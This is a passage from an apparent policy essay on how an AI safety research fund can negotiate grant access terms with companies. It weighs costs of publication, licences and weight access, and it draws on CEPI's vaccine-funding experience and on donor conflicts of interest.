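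With $2 million, the fund gets the results and a delayed licence. Other developers will have to write their own replacement for the missing internal code, which makes the licence less valuable than it seems. With $8 million, other developers can use the tool immediately and outside researchers can check whether it works. The weights remain unavailable even if the fund pays the full $10 million, which would cover terms costing less than $9 million.

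The company should accept the second set of terms for any grant above K + T − B, or $6.2 million. The fund could therefore offer slightly more than that instead of $8 million, and spend the nearly $1.8 million it saves on another project. In practice, the fund does not know the company's private benefit or how much the terms would cost the company, and the company has a reason to exaggerate that cost. Inviting several companies to apply would help, because one that exaggerates could lose the grant to another.

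The result would change if a rival funder offered the company $2 million without conditions, because the company could gain $1 million by accepting. The fund could then obtain no terms for its own $2 million, which is roughly the position CEPI was in with Moderna in 2020. If the fund offered $8 million, it could ask for terms costing the company up to $6 million, so it could still obtain the larger set.

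The fund also has to consider what the company would do without a grant. If the private benefit were $12 million, the company would build the tool anyway and gain $2 million. It would then accept a grant only if the access terms cost it less than the grant, and the fund would be paying for access alone. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise happen. That rule is sensible for most grants, but paying a company to open up a tool it has already built may be cheaper than paying somebody else to build another.

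The example suggests that a small fund can insist on publication and a narrow step-in right without losing many companies. It should ask for more demanding terms when it pays more, and never require a copy of the weights. The *CEPI Workshop Report* describes a similar division, which presenters at the workshop proposed and called "Zero-Day Contracting". Researchers would click to accept standard terms for early work, and CEPI would save full negotiations for vaccines that reach human trials. An AI safety fund would have to include the basic access clauses in its standard terms, because a company might never need a second grant.

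Funders can protect themselves further by all asking for the same minimum access terms. During negotiations on the international Pandemic Agreement, CEPI urged governments to restore a provision on conditions for publicly funded research, such as data sharing, technology transfer and price. The agreement that countries adopted in May 2025 requires them to develop policies on access terms in public research funding for pandemic products, according to DNDi (2026), a non-profit that develops medicines for neglected diseases. The agreement does not apply to AI safety, but AI funders could voluntarily agree on a common minimum. A company could then not avoid a publication clause by going to another public funder.

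### When a donor also applies for a grant

A company that both donates to a fund and receives grants from it may help write the terms of its own grants. This could happen at the Alignment Project, where funding partners, including some AI companies, set additional terms for company applicants, according to the AI Security Institute. A donor could set lenient terms for itself or strict ones for a competing start-up.

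Banning donors from receiving grants would be the simplest remedy, but it would exclude the leading companies, which are among the few organisations that can study their own most advanced models in depth. A ban might also discourage donations, though a company that donates only in the hope of getting the money back adds little to the fund.

A less drastic rule would separate donations from decisions about contract terms. Donors would pay into the common pool before the fund opened a call for proposals, and the fund would publish its standard contract at the same time. Companies could comment publicly on the draft. Board members from governments, charities and universities would vote on it, along with a representative of a small AI developer that needs the results. A donor that won a grant would have to accept the standard contract unchanged, even if other companies could negotiate.

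Outsiders also need to see the signed terms, as Public Citizen and its allies argued in CEPI's case. CureVac's contract provided for a public summary of its terms and conditions. An AI safety fund could go further by publishing every contract and redacting only security details and genuine trade secrets. If a donor obtained a longer publication delay than a university did, the donor's competitors and critics could find the clause and ask the board to explain it.
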